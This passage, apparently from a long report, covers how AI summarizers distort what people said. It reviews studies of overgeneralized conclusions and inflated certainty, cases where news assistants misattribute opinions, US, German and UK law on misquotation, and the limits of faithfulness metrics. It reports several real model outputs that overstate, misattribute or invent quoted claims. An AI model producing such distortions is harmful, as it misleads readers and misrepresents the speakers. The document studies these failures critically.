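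Researchers have studied changes in scope more systematically. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and compared their conclusions with the originals. They checked whether a summary broadened a conclusion by turning a finding about the people in a study into a statement about a whole category of people, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation. One abstract concluded that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, although the conclusion, as Peters and Chin-Yee quote it, did not mention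 safety.

When simply asked to summarize 100 medical abstracts, Llama 3.3 70B introduced a broad conclusion that the abstract lacked in 71% of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48%, DeepSeek in 29% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them worse. DeepSeek's rate rose to 67%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 8%. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some models' summaries of full articles with summaries experts wrote for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

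The measure is strict, however. It counted the change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an overgeneralization, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad statements are justified and useful. All the models they tested date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Abstracts also differ from speeches, though the same fault appears in answers about the news. When the BBC asked about bird flu, ChatGPT gave the number of cases in "the UK and Europe" as seven, which was the number for the UK alone.

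### Certainty and the reporting verb

Words and phrases such as "may", "suggests" and "I think" are *hedges*, which weaken a claim. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested how well models preserve the certainty of what they rewrite. They gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings, to paraphrase or to rewrite as if for the New York Times. They also supplied 800 sentences from radiology reports, to paraphrase or to simplify for a patient. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each rewrite with its source, in both orders and without labels, and judged which expressed more certainty. If $c$ stands for the certainty a text expresses, a rewrite distorts it whenever

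$$c(\text{rewrite}) - c(\text{source}) \neq 0,$$

and a positive difference means that the model made the claim sound surer.

Averaged over the four tasks, the models changed the certainty of 30% to 49% of the sentences. They did worst at news rewriting, where Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each changed about 75%. Journalists' versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals 24% of the time, but the comparison is loose because the journalists may have had more information and different aims. Most of the models strengthened claims one and a half to two times as often as they weakened them. One radiology report listed a lung disease among the possible explanations for what the scan showed, and a model's paraphrase gave it as the cause.

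Larger models didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 still changed the certainty of 56% of the findings it rewrote as news. GPT-5.4 changed 46%, strengthening 15% and weakening about twice as many. Speakers could object to weakened claims too. For example, a mayor who has firmly promised to reopen a library won't want readers to think she is only considering it.

When the models paraphrased or summarized whole academic abstracts, fewer of the claims changed in certainty, between 15% and 25%. Increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. Belem and colleagues treat these figures as a first indication because they have checked their measure against human judgements for sentences but not yet for whole documents.

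Repeated paraphrasing can make the distortion worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences and then its own paraphrases, it had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. With the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first round. News often goes through several rounds of paraphrasing, since a model that summarizes an article about a speech is working from a journalist's paraphrase.

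Belem and colleagues cut the distortion in news rewrites from 64% to 42% by telling the models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty. The remaining errors were split about evenly between overstating certainty and understating it. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's choice of words least random, because this reduced overgeneralization in their tests. But in Belem and colleagues' tests, the same setting consistently increased the distortion of certainty.

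*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that when models shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, they tended to remove conversational hedges, though the size of the effect depended on how the researchers supplied the text. Formal hedges sometimes increased, but by less than conversational hedges decreased. A summary of a talk could therefore sound suitably careful while leaving out the speaker's own expressions of doubt. Some of the hedges removed are only verbal habits, which a human editor would also cut.

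The reporting verb can also change how a claim sounds. "Said" is close to neutral. "Admitted" implies that the claim is true and that the speaker would rather not have said it, while "claimed" suggests that the reporter has doubts. "Asserted" is the simplest case. On Davidson's account, "Jones asserted that Entebbe is equatorial" is true only if Jones uttered something with that content as an assertion, so "asserted" would be wrong if Jones had been asking a question or telling a joke. For "admitted" to be accurate, the reporter must also be right about the facts and how the speaker saw them.

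There is little direct evidence on how models choose these verbs when they report speech. Belem and colleagues noticed stronger verbs such as "discovered" in the news rewrites. Those rewrites were about research findings, so they show that models change such verbs, but not how often they do so when reporting a politician's words.

### Whose view it is, and what was left out

A summary can report an opinion accurately but attribute it to the wrong person or to no one. When Czech Radio asked Microsoft's Copilot what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The claim came from an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, and the Czech evaluator objected to Copilot presenting an interviewee's remarks this way. Readers needed to know the opinion was Vondra's to decide how much weight to give it.

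Google's Gemini attributed an opinion to the Swedish broadcaster SVT that it didn't hold. Asked whether Orbán was a dictator, the assistant named SVT among the "critics" who argue that his reforms have undermined democratic institutions. SVT's evaluator called this "deeply troubling", which is understandable because the broadcaster is supposed to be impartial. In a similar error, an assistant credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of climate change and forest fires that came from a researcher at Imperial College London. News reports often attribute claims to other people, as when a broadcaster reports that critics say something. If an assistant drops that attribution, the claim appears to be the broadcaster's own.

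*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes this problem in a checklist for models that grade summaries. One question is how far the summary attributes claims to the same people, studies or evidence as the source does, without "generalizing to broader consensus". It is listed under certainty, which makes sense because a view attributed to no one sounds like common knowledge.

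Leaving out context can mislead even when everything that remains is correct. ChatGPT's answer to a question from the Flemish broadcaster VRT included the claim that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, only 29 of those events had enough relevant data, and climate change had made 25 of them worse. A reader would have inferred a share of about one in nine, but the share was about six in seven among the events that researchers could assess. A paraphrase of the mayor's library promise that drops its condition misleads in the same way, as does a word-for-word clip that stops too early. In another of the toolkit's cases, Copilot drew on a Czech radio debate between two people with opposing views but included only one of those views.

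### Does the source entail it?

One way to check a paraphrase is to ask whether the source *entails* it, meaning that the paraphrase must be true if the source is. Automatic summary checkers estimate something similar. When applied to the content of a report, the test catches additions well. Nothing in the Yle article entailed the point about the judiciary, and "may have cost us riders" does not entail that the riders have gone.

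The entailment test also passes false reports. In *Weak Speech Reports*, Abreu Zavaleta imagines that Anna says, "Bob and Carla passed the exam." Her sentence entails that Carla passed the exam or pandas are cute, because an "or" sentence is true whenever either half is. But it would be false to report that Anna said this, since she said nothing about pandas. Entailment also has trouble with summaries people would actually write. If someone asks whether Bob passed, the answer "Anna said that Carla passed" is true and entailed, yet it suggests that Anna didn't mention Bob. And a checker that uses only the words "That was, like, really good" will approve a report that the speaker enjoyed the talk, even if the speaker was being sarcastic.

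The test can also reject good reports. "I didn't fail any students" doesn't entail that Alice passed, since she might not have been in the class. Davies, in *A (contingent) content-parthood analysis of indirect speech reports*, therefore requires that a true report give *part* of what the speaker said, rather than something it entails. The pandas are not part of Anna's remark. Davies also lets the parts of a remark depend on the facts, so Alice's passing is part of the professor's remark if she is one of his students. Abreu Zavaleta instead accepts only reports that follow from the speaker's words alone and don't raise possibilities the speaker didn't raise. Davies's version is closer to how people talk, but it is riskier for a model, which has to get the background facts right.

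Testing for entailment also favours vague paraphrases, because the less a paraphrase claims, the more easily the source entails it. Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, encountered this vagueness when they had a model combine researchers' notes on 12 American health centres. The researchers' own synthesis described specific benefits and obstacles of remote appointments, such as easier access for rural patients and older patients' preference for in-person visits. The model attributed the differences between centres to providers' preferences and patients' "comfort or access to technology". Ronaghi and colleagues complained that such summaries were too general for the centres to act on, even where they weren't wrong.

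### Would the speaker accept it?

Abreu Zavaleta proposes a useful check for doubtful cases, which is to imagine the speaker interrupting with "Wait a moment!" Anna could reasonably protest that she said nothing about pandas, but not that she said nothing about Carla. The check also rules out reporting that the woman who mentioned Julia spoke of Ann's daughter, since she could truthfully say that she never had.

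But speakers' interests can affect which reports they accept. If a reporter leaves out the inspection and writes that the library will reopen in May, the mayor may welcome the inaccurate report. A politician who regrets a remark may reject a fair report of it. Speakers also forget what they said, as Jon Franklin found when nobody complained about the quotations he had actually changed. Abreu Zavaleta asks only what a fully informed speaker could *reasonably* say, which rules out most of these reactions. Someone other than the speaker then has to decide what is reasonable, and for a summary that is usually an editor who wasn't there.

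### Would readers draw the same conclusions?

The remaining test compares what readers would conclude from the paraphrase with what they would have concluded from the original. It handles omissions better than entailment does because it accounts for what readers will assume about the missing part. The 25 weather events and the answer that left out Bob both fail this test.

The test can give different results for different readers. When the friend said "Ann's younger daughter," the listener learned where the girl had gone, just as he would have from the original if he had known her name. But Ann concluded from the same report that the speaker knew her secret. The report therefore passes the test for the listener and fails it for Ann, and a published summary has a much larger audience.

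Readers also differ about how certain a claim sounds. To check their measure, Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two versions of a claim sounded more certain. The participants' agreement was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A reader who sees no difference between "may cause" and "causes" will draw the same conclusions from both, so for that reader a paraphrase that drops the hedge passes the test, even though the speaker said only "may".

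The mayor's remark about the bus timetable, "I think that's on us", is a milder case. The summary "The mayor said the city was to blame" fails the entailment test because it drops "I think". She could reasonably object, though she might not if she wanted to look forthright. Many readers would take both versions as an apology, but the city's lawyers would see a clear difference. "The mayor said she thought the city was to blame" keeps her qualification and is only two words longer.

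## When altered words become legally false

Libel is a false written statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a speaker who sues for libel over a misquotation must therefore prove that the altered words convey something false and harmful about them, as well as that the quotation is inaccurate. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc., et al* (1991) is the leading case on how far a writer can change a quotation before it becomes legally false.

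### The interviews and the tapes

Jeffrey Masson was a professor of Sanskrit who retrained as a psychoanalyst. In 1980 Kurt Eissler and Anna Freud, Sigmund Freud's daughter, hired him as projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives. He became disillusioned with Freud's ideas and presented his own theories in a 1981 lecture, and the board dismissed him soon afterwards. Janet Malcolm, who wrote for the New Yorker, recorded more than 40 hours of interviews with him. The magazine published her long article in December 1983, and Knopf reissued it as a book. Much of it consists of long quotations in which Masson appears to describe himself. A Boston Globe reviewer called the Masson of the book a "grandiose egotist" and added that this was not Malcolm's verdict, because "his own words reveal this psychological profile".

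When Masson complained to the New York Times Book Review that the book was distorted, Malcolm answered that he had said everything she quoted "almost word for word", with changes only for syntax. She offered to play the tapes to the editors whenever they had "40 or 50 short hours to spare". Masson sued. The tapes supported some of the quotations he had challenged, and those dropped out of the case. None of the remaining six matched the tapes exactly. Malcolm said that some of the conversations had taken place on walks, in cars or while her recorder was broken, and that she had typed up her notes and thrown away the handwritten originals. Masson denied that she had taken any notes.

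The lower courts ended the case by summary judgment, which a judge may grant without a trial only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore had to assume that Masson was telling the truth wherever the tapes did not contradict him. It did not find that Malcolm had invented anything. She denied doing so, as Goodale noted in his New York Law Journal column, and conceded it only for the motion.

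The table compares the disputed passages with the closest remarks on the tapes. The last column gives the Court's view of whether a jury could find a material difference in meaning.

| In the article | On the tapes | Material difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Eissler and Anna Freud treated him like "an intellectual gigolo", to enjoy in private but not take out in public. | They thought him "a private asset but a public liability" and "much too junior" to be seen with. | Yes |
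| He would have made Freud's house a centre of scholarship but also "a place of sex, women, fun". | Freud's library was "priceless". Elsewhere, he and another analyst planned "great parties" in the house and meant to "pass women on to each other". | Yes, but a closer question |
| He took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better". | He "just liked it", and it was partly "a return to the roots". | No |
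| His remark in the lecture that psychoanalysis is sterile was "totally gratuitous. I don't know why I put it in." | The remark was "possibly, gratuitously offensive", but he made it because he believed it. | Yes |
| Analysts would call him, after Freud, "the greatest analyst who ever lived". | "I hold a position that no other analyst holds, including, alas, Freud." | Yes |
| Eissler asked him to keep quiet because it was "the honorable thing to do", but "he had the wrong man". | Eissler also told him that he would "save face" and might get his job back. | Yes |

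Part of the "greatest analyst" passage was genuine. It ends with "Analysis stands or falls with me now", which Masson did say on tape. When Malcolm told him that this was a very grandiose thing to say, he answered that it had to do with the things he had discovered and not with him. The article printed the boast but left out his answer. The "wrong man" passage consists almost entirely of Masson's own words, but the article cut two of Eissler's inducements without marking the omission. The cut made Masson's refusal of a deal look like a refusal to behave honourably.

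### How a false quotation does harm

Justice Kennedy, who wrote the majority opinion, described two ways in which an invented quotation can injure someone. It can attribute a false factual claim to the speaker, as when a newspaper makes up a quotation in which an official admits to a conviction for a serious crime. It can also suggest an unpleasant trait or attitude, through the way the speaker talks or the mere fact that he said such a thing, even if the remark is true. John Lennon once said that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a magazine had invented that remark, it could have hurt him however popular the Beatles were. Similarly, quoting Masson as calling himself the greatest analyst who ever lived might damage him whether or not he is.

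Readers also find a damaging remark easier to believe when it comes from the person it damages. Kennedy compared this with the rule of evidence that lets courts hear what people have said against their own interests, on the assumption that people don't say such things unless they are true.

Kennedy accepted that quotation marks do not always indicate a speaker's actual words. A California court had dismissed a claim over a television reviewer's imaginary conversation between two people at a station, because no reasonable reader would have thought it took place. A writer who says she has recreated dialogue from memory may also have a defence. Nothing in Malcolm's article suggested that the dialogue was imaginary or recreated, and the New Yorker had a reputation for scrupulous accuracy, so a jury could find that reasonable readers would take the quotations as nearly verbatim.

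### What actual malice means

The two sides agreed that Masson was a public figure, so he had to prove *actual malice*. The Supreme Court introduced this requirement in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) to protect criticism of public officials. Actual malice means that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, which is more than carelessness. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence that the writer "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the statement or was highly aware that it was probably false. The term does not refer to spite, and Kennedy thought it was so confusing that judges should avoid it in jury instructions.

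The requirement is awkward to apply to quotations because a writer who deliberately changes a speaker's words knows that she has changed them. If any change made a quotation false, she would knowingly publish a falsehood every time she tidied a sentence. The Court therefore had to decide what makes a quotation false before it could consider what Malcolm knew.

The court found enough evidence about what Malcolm knew for a jury to decide the question. Many of the printed passages resembled passages on the tapes except for a phrase that someone had added or altered. She had the tapes and no tight deadline, so she could have checked her draft against them, while a reporter on a breaking story might not have time to do so. She had told the New Yorker's editor that all the quotations came from the tapes, and her accounts of the unrecorded conversations were not entirely consistent.

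### The material-change test

Masson accepted that a writer may correct grammar and syntax, but argued that anyone who knowingly changes more than that has published a knowing falsehood. Kennedy rejected this rule partly because of how journalists work. An interviewer with only notes has to reconstruct sentences, and knows that some of the words will be her own. Even with a recording, someone has to add punctuation, make sense of rambling answers and decide what to do when a speaker says one name and plainly means another. Kennedy also saw no way for a court to separate "cleaning up" from other changes except by asking what the sentence means to a reasonable reader.

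His other reason was that libel law exists to compensate people for damage to their reputations, so it has long overlooked small inaccuracies if the "sting" of a statement, the part that hurts, is true. A statement counts as false only if it would affect a reader's mind differently from the truth. Kennedy applied the same principle to quotations, writing that deliberately changing a speaker's words does not amount to knowing falsity unless it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". He included in that meaning what the speaker's manner, or the fact that they said it at all, conveys about them. So a quotation can count as false because it makes someone sound arrogant, even if it gets their opinions right.

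The federal appeals court had gone too far in the other direction. It had protected an altered quotation as long as it was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. That phrase came from two earlier Supreme Court cases in which writers had to interpret something unclear, and neither involved invented quotations. In one, a government report on police brutality was ambiguous about how far to believe an alleged incident, and Time magazine summarized it without mentioning that the incident was only an allegation. In the other, a reviewer for Consumer Reports had tried to describe how a pair of loudspeakers sounded.

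Kennedy held that this latitude ends where a reasonable reader would take a quotation as verbatim. The reader then understands the quotation marks to mean that the author is reporting the speaker's words, not interpreting them. If journalists could put their interpretations in quotation marks without fear of liability, readers could not tell the speaker's words from the author's, and public figures might become warier of talking to the press. An AI summary may well be a rational interpretation of someone's views, but that would not excuse a writer who knowingly presented it as a quotation.

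### Two passages, step by step

"It sounded better" was the only one of the six passages that the Court did not consider materially different from the tapes, although a reader would take the words as Masson's. On the tape, he explained that his grandfather had changed the family name from Moussaieff to Masson in France to hide his Jewishness. Masson had changed it back because he "just liked it" and as a return to family tradition, but his wife at the time objected that nobody could spell or pronounce it, so he made it his middle name. Someone who read the article or heard the tape would conclude that he took up an old family name because he preferred it. The article omits the return to his roots, which makes the choice sound a little more frivolous, but a frivolous reason for choosing a middle name hardly harms anyone. Because the change isn't material, it doesn't matter whether Malcolm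 knew that Masson had never said the words.

"I don't know why I put it in" also gives Masson's reason for something he did, and again a reader would take the words as his. On the tape, he told Malcolm that he had called psychoanalysis sterile because it was true, and that he felt he had to say one thing he really believed even though the audience wouldn't like it. The article therefore shows him insulting his colleagues at the last minute without knowing why, when on the tape he says he did it out of conviction. The change is material and could injure a scholar, whose reputation depends on having reasons for what he says. Malcolm's knowledge matters only once the change is found to be material, and a jury could infer from the evidence that she had altered the words knowingly or recklessly.

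A comparison of wording would have reversed the ranking of these two passages. "It sounded better" shares almost no words with "just liked it", while "gratuitous" in the damaging version echoes Masson's actual word, "gratuitously".

### The partial dissent and the trials

Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, thought the majority had overcomplicated a simple question. Under its rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." In his view, putting words in quotation marks asserts that a person spoke them. On the facts the Court had to assume, Malcolm knew that Masson had not spoken the quoted words, so attributing them to him was a knowing falsehood by any definition.

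White did not think every misquotation should lead to damages. If Malcolm had falsely quoted Masson as saying that he wore contact lenses, a judge could dismiss the claim because nobody could find the statement libellous. But White treated whether a statement was libellous as a separate question from whether she had lied, and he thought the majority was letting judges decide how much a misquotation mattered when a jury should. He also saw no reason why reporters who have to reconstruct what someone said couldn't do so without quotation marks.

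Among these six passages, the disagreement affected only "It sounded better". The two rules differ more when a speaker did say something discreditable about himself and a reporter, working from notes, quotes it in different words with the same meaning. Under White's rule, she has knowingly published a falsehood that makes the speaker look bad, and she would lose her First Amendment protection even though readers have learned nothing untrue about him. Kennedy thought that result unacceptable. White's rule is closer to what newsrooms ask of reporters, but Kennedy's better fits libel law, which exists to repair reputations. According to AJR's *The Press & the Law*, journalists who could accept the ruling were mostly content with its constitutional standard.

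The case went back to the lower courts, where it was tried before a jury twice, first in 1993. Masson lost the second trial because the jury found that Malcolm had not written the quotations with the recklessness libel requires, although it found that some were false and one was defamatory, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*.

### Exact words with a false meaning

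Kennedy mentioned in passing that an exact quotation can distort meaning when a writer takes it out of context. Schroeder (2010) applied that remark to a television clip in *Price v. Stossel*, writing for the same appeals court whose "rational interpretation" rule the Supreme Court had rejected.

In March 2007 the ABC programme 20/20 broadcast a report on wealthy preachers. The correspondent, John Stossel, introduced a clip of the televangelist Frederick Price with the words "boasts that". In the clip, Price said from the pulpit, "I live in a 25-room mansion. I have my own $6 million yacht," and went on to list a jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars. Price had said every word, but he was speaking as an imaginary man who had everything except a spiritual life. ABC broadcast a correction and an apology in May, and Price sued.

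A trial judge dismissed the claim early, under a California law against lawsuits that aim to silence people. He compared the clip with what Price owned and found it "substantially true", because Price had a $4.6 million house and a Rolls-Royce and travelled in his church's jet.

Schroeder held that this was the wrong comparison. When a writer makes a claim about someone in her own voice, a court compares it with the facts. In an earlier California case, for example, a website had called a candidate a "Dead Beat Dad" who owed his family thousands, and the court looked at what he admitted about his debts. But when a writer presents the claim as a quotation, the court must compare the meaning of the quotation as published with the meaning of the speaker's words in their original context. Price appeared to describe his own wealth in the clip, but in the sermon he was telling a story about somebody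 else, so what he actually owned was irrelevant to the comparison.

A court would likewise compare the mayor's clipped promise, "I will not raise property taxes this year," with her whole sentence, including the condition about the province's grant, and would not consider whether taxes went up.

Viewers believed they had watched Price boast about his wealth in a sermon, and a boast can harm a preacher even if it is accurate. ABC's position still has some appeal, because Price preached that God rewards believers with money and had talked about his own prosperity elsewhere, so viewers may have come away with a roughly correct idea of how he lived. The court did not decide whether Price could prove fault or damages, because ABC had challenged only the claim that the clip was false. That limited challenge spared ABC from handing over evidence about its intentions. ABC argued that the judges had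 misapplied Masson, but the court refused to rehear the case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

### German law and the speaker's own image

Under US libel law, a speaker has no remedy for a misquotation that doesn't harm his reputation. The Poilievre misquotation would probably count as false under the Masson test, since a demand that defectors resign at once means something different from a proposal to let voters petition. But opposition leaders often say harsher things, so he would struggle to show that it had harmed his reputation. As a public figure, he would also have to prove that someone at the Times knew or strongly suspected that it was false.

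German law protects a speaker in that position. Its postwar constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees human dignity and the free development of one's personality. In the 1950s the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, used these guarantees to develop a general "right of personality" that people can enforce against each other (background to *Princess Soraya*, Federal Constitutional Court, 1973). In an early case, a lawyer wrote to a newspaper on behalf of a client, and the paper cut his letter and printed it among the letters from readers. He complained to the Federal Court of Justice that this made a professional demand look like a reader's opinion.

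The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980* (1980), known as the Eppler decision, extended the right to cover invented statements that do not dishonour the supposed speaker. Before a state election in 1976, the Christian Democrats had given their speakers a model speech saying that Erhard Eppler, the regional leader of the Social Democrats, wanted to test the economy's resilience. Eppler denied ever saying this, either literally or in spirit. The judges agreed that the statement was not dishonourable, but held that people are entitled to decide how they present themselves in public, and that a false attribution can violate this right if it damages their "self-defined social image". Courts must therefore consider how the person sees himself, and may not rely on their own view that the invented remark sounds like him.

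Eppler still lost. The lower court had been unable to establish whether he had made the remark, and the constitutional judges saw no reason to depart from the usual rule that the person suing must prove his case. They accepted that it is hard to prove that one never said something. To ease that burden and give him something to refute, they required the other side to specify when, how and to whom he had allegedly said it, which the Christian Democrats had done.

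The same judges decided the novelist Heinrich Böll's case on the same day. In November 1974, after terrorists murdered the president of Berlin's Court of Appeal, a television commentator blamed intellectuals for creating the conditions for it. He said Böll had called the constitutional state a "dungheap", saw in it only "residues of rotting power, defended with ratlike rage", and accused it of pursuing terrorists "in a merciless hunt". Böll sued for 100,000 marks, and an appeal court awarded him 40,000.

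The Federal Court of Justice overturned the award with an argument much like the one the US Supreme Court later rejected. It accepted that the speech containing the words about rotting power was mainly about the role of art, and that the article about a merciless hunt was mainly an attack on parts of the press. But it held that a quotation of an ambiguous speaker is accurate if it follows a reading that an average listener could defend. It found the "dungheap" quotation untrue, but thought it added nothing to the damage done by the other two.

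The Federal Constitutional Court's *Böll-decision* (1980) set that judgment aside. Readers take a quotation as fact rather than as a critic's opinion they can dispute, so the person quoted seems to be testifying against himself. If a quotation only had to match a defensible reading of Böll's words, listeners rather than Böll would decide what he had said. The judges held that freedom of opinion does not protect misquotation, because false information doesn't help people form opinions. They rejected deadlines as an excuse, since quoting someone correctly is not an unreasonable burden.

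They also set a duty for ambiguous remarks. A critic may interpret such remarks as he likes, but he must make clear that the interpretation is his own, so that the audience knows it is hearing an opinion and can judge it. The commentator could have done this without effort or loss of time. The court has since confirmed the duty, including in a case that the complainant lost (Federal Constitutional Court, 2012). Television viewers can't see quotation marks, so the duty must depend on whether an audience would think it was hearing the speaker's own statement.

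After Böll won, his case returned to the Federal Court of Justice, which had to consider whether the violation or the commentator's fault was serious enough to justify damages. The German right is broader than the American one because it applies even when a misquotation doesn't disgrace the speaker, but the speaker may still have to show a grave wrong to be awarded any damages.

### The UK right against false authorship

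The UK has a narrower protection against the misuse of a person's name. The section of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act headed *False attribution of work* (1988) gives people the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as its author. The attribution can be express or implied, and anyone who issues copies to the public with a false one infringes the right. Before the 1988 Act, this was the country's only moral right (a right that protects an author's connection to a work), according to Osborne Clarke's *Moral rights a non event again*.

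In *Moore v News of the World*, a 1972 case under an earlier version of the law, a woman said that an article gave readers the false impression that she had written it. The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge was right to let the jury decide what impression the article gave.

A later case shows that a disclaimer may not be enough to correct a false impression of who wrote something. In 1997 the London Evening Standard ran a weekly parody called "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", with a photograph of Clark, a member of Parliament who had published popular diaries. An introduction below the heading named the real writer, Peter Bradshaw, in capitals and explained that he was imagining what Clark might have written. *Format of parodied Clark diaries was deceptive* (O'Hanlon, 1998) reports that the judge found a substantial number of readers would still think Clark was the author. The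 judge ordered the newspaper to stop using that format, but said it could keep publishing parodies if it made Bradshaw's authorship clear enough.

The right fits an invented interview better than an invented sentence. The Freelance's *Lapdancer protects morals* describes a woman who sued the publisher of Nuts magazine over a purported interview with her. She said that the magazine had taken most of the quotations from another paper and made up the rest. Her solicitor had previously settled a similar claim by an actor for "decent damages", though a settlement is weak evidence of how a court would have ruled. When an article under a reporter's name contains a single false quotation, only that sentence is attributed to the speaker, and it may be too short to count as a literary work.

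### One interpretation in three forms

Under both the American and the German decisions, a writer's legal position can depend on how the writer presents an inaccurate interpretation. Suppose a mayor says of the bus timetable, "I think that's on us," and a columnist misreads this ordinary apology as a confession that she is unfit for office. He could publish that interpretation in any of three forms.

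| Form | What he writes | What readers would think |
|---|---|---|
| Marked interpretation | The mayor said, "I think that's on us." To me, that is a confession that she is unfit for office. | The columnist has drawn a harsh conclusion from her apology. |
| Paraphrase | The mayor conceded that she is unfit for office. | She said something to that effect. |
| Quotation | "I am unfit for office," the mayor said. | She used those words. |

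The marked interpretation is the easiest to defend, because readers can see what the mayor said and reject the columnist's conclusion. In the Price case, Schroeder applied similar reasoning to the complaint that ABC had implied Price's ministry lacked transparency. The programme had shown viewers how a watchdog put ministries on its list of "bad guys", and US law protects a speaker who sets out the facts behind his conclusion. The columnist would also have met the German duty, because he says the interpretation is his.

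The paraphrase is riskier. An American court might allow him some leeway if the mayor's words had been ambiguous, as the Supreme Court did for Time magazine, but "that's on us" is hard to read this way. The Böll decision would probably count against him too, since it requires anyone presenting another person's statement to make clear whether they are reproducing or interpreting it.

The quotation is the hardest to defend. The columnist can't argue that it is a reasonable interpretation, because readers take quotation marks to mean that he isn't interpreting. A court would compare his sentence with hers and find a material change in meaning that could plainly damage a mayor. In the United States she would still have to prove that he knew this or was reckless about it, which would be easier if he had been in the room.

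Adding "in my view" does not make every claim legally safe. Kennedy recalled that the Court had refused a year earlier to exempt everything labeled opinion from defamation law, because an opinion can imply a fact. A columnist who writes "In my view, the mayor takes bribes" still suggests that they know of some bribes.

The quotation marks turned the AI tool's inaccurate summary of Poilievre's views into a false statement about what he had said. If the Times reporter had printed the summary as her own interpretation, next to what he said in April, readers could have seen that he proposed a petition and that "turncoats" was not his word.

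## What faithfulness metrics can and cannot see

A company whose model writes thousands of summaries a day can't check every quotation against a recording by hand, so it needs a program to do it. Researchers have built many programs that measure faithfulness, but nearly all of them check for errors in content rather than wording.

### What researchers count as an error

The usual definitions of hallucination come from Maynez and colleagues, who had annotators mark every unsupported string of words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. A string was an *intrinsic hallucination* if it misrepresented material in the article, and an *extrinsic hallucination* if it added material that wasn't there. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would run for mayor of London, probably against Sadiq Khan. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which was intrinsic because it combined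 the article's facts incorrectly. Another system's summary referred to "Nigel Goldsmith", which was extrinsic because the article contained no such name.

Additions were much more common than distortions. They were common even in the sentences BBC journalists wrote to introduce the articles, because journalists add things they know. The systems had less knowledge to draw on, and over 90% of their additions were false.

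Under these definitions, a paraphrase is not a hallucination, and neither is anything a reader could infer from the article. This makes sense for summaries, which are mostly paraphrase. But Maynez and colleagues made no exception for words inside quotation marks, so a reworded quotation with the right meaning counts as faithful.

Later researchers sorted errors into finer categories. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) describes using a model to corrupt correct summaries with a chosen type of error, such as a wrong verb, object, person or circumstance. Every type on its list makes the summary's content disagree with the source, so none covers a sentence that keeps the content and changes only the words.

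### How a checker scores a summary

Many checkers first split the summary into *claims*, short statements that can be true or false on their own. "The mayor said the library would reopen in May and the pool in June" contains two claims. The checker scores each claim against the source and combines the scores. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, also tested checkers that read the whole summary at once, and the strongest general models did better that way.

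One of the three common ways to score a claim is with an *entailment* model, which estimates the probability that the source entails the claim. Early versions compared the claim with one source sentence at a time, and later ones used longer passages.

A *question-answering* check turns the claim into a question, answers it from the source and compares that answer with the claim. In tests by Maynez and colleagues, its results barely correlated with human judgements of faithfulness (0.04, where 1 is perfect), while the correlation for entailment scores reached 0.43. One summary said an actor, James Davis, had described being "locked in a caravan". The generated question was who had said he was locked in a caravan. Because it already contained the quoted words, it tested only the name. The answer from the article was "Davis", so the summary passed, although the annotators had marked part of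 it as hallucinated.

A *judge* is a general language model instructed to decide whether the source supports the claim. Developers can specify what counts as an error, so they could tell it to be strict about quotation marks.

The last step is to combine the scores. Suppose that $D$ is the source, $S$ is a summary with claims $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and $s(D, c_i)$ is the checker's score for one claim, between 0 and 1. A simple faithfulness score is the share of claims that reach a chosen threshold $\tau$:

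$$F(D,S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[s(D,c_i) \ge \tau\right]$$

The term after the summation sign is 1 if the claim passes and 0 if it fails. A summary with nine good claims and one invented quotation therefore scores 0.9, even though the checker catches the quotation. A stricter rule uses the lowest result instead of the average, so the same summary scores 0.

Researchers usually define a summary as faithful only if every sentence in it is, but the people who label summaries don't always follow that rule. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five models score each sentence of summaries that people had already rated as a whole. On two of the four benchmarks, the human ratings matched the average sentence score better than the lowest one for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

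The researchers also examined summaries that people had rated faithful but in which all five models rejected the same sentence or sentences. A reviewer checked samples of the rejected sentences and confirmed 50% to 89% of them as errors, depending on the benchmark. A checker can therefore agree well with human ratings partly by passing summaries that contain one bad sentence, and a fabricated quotation may be the only bad sentence in a summary.

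### How accurate the checkers are

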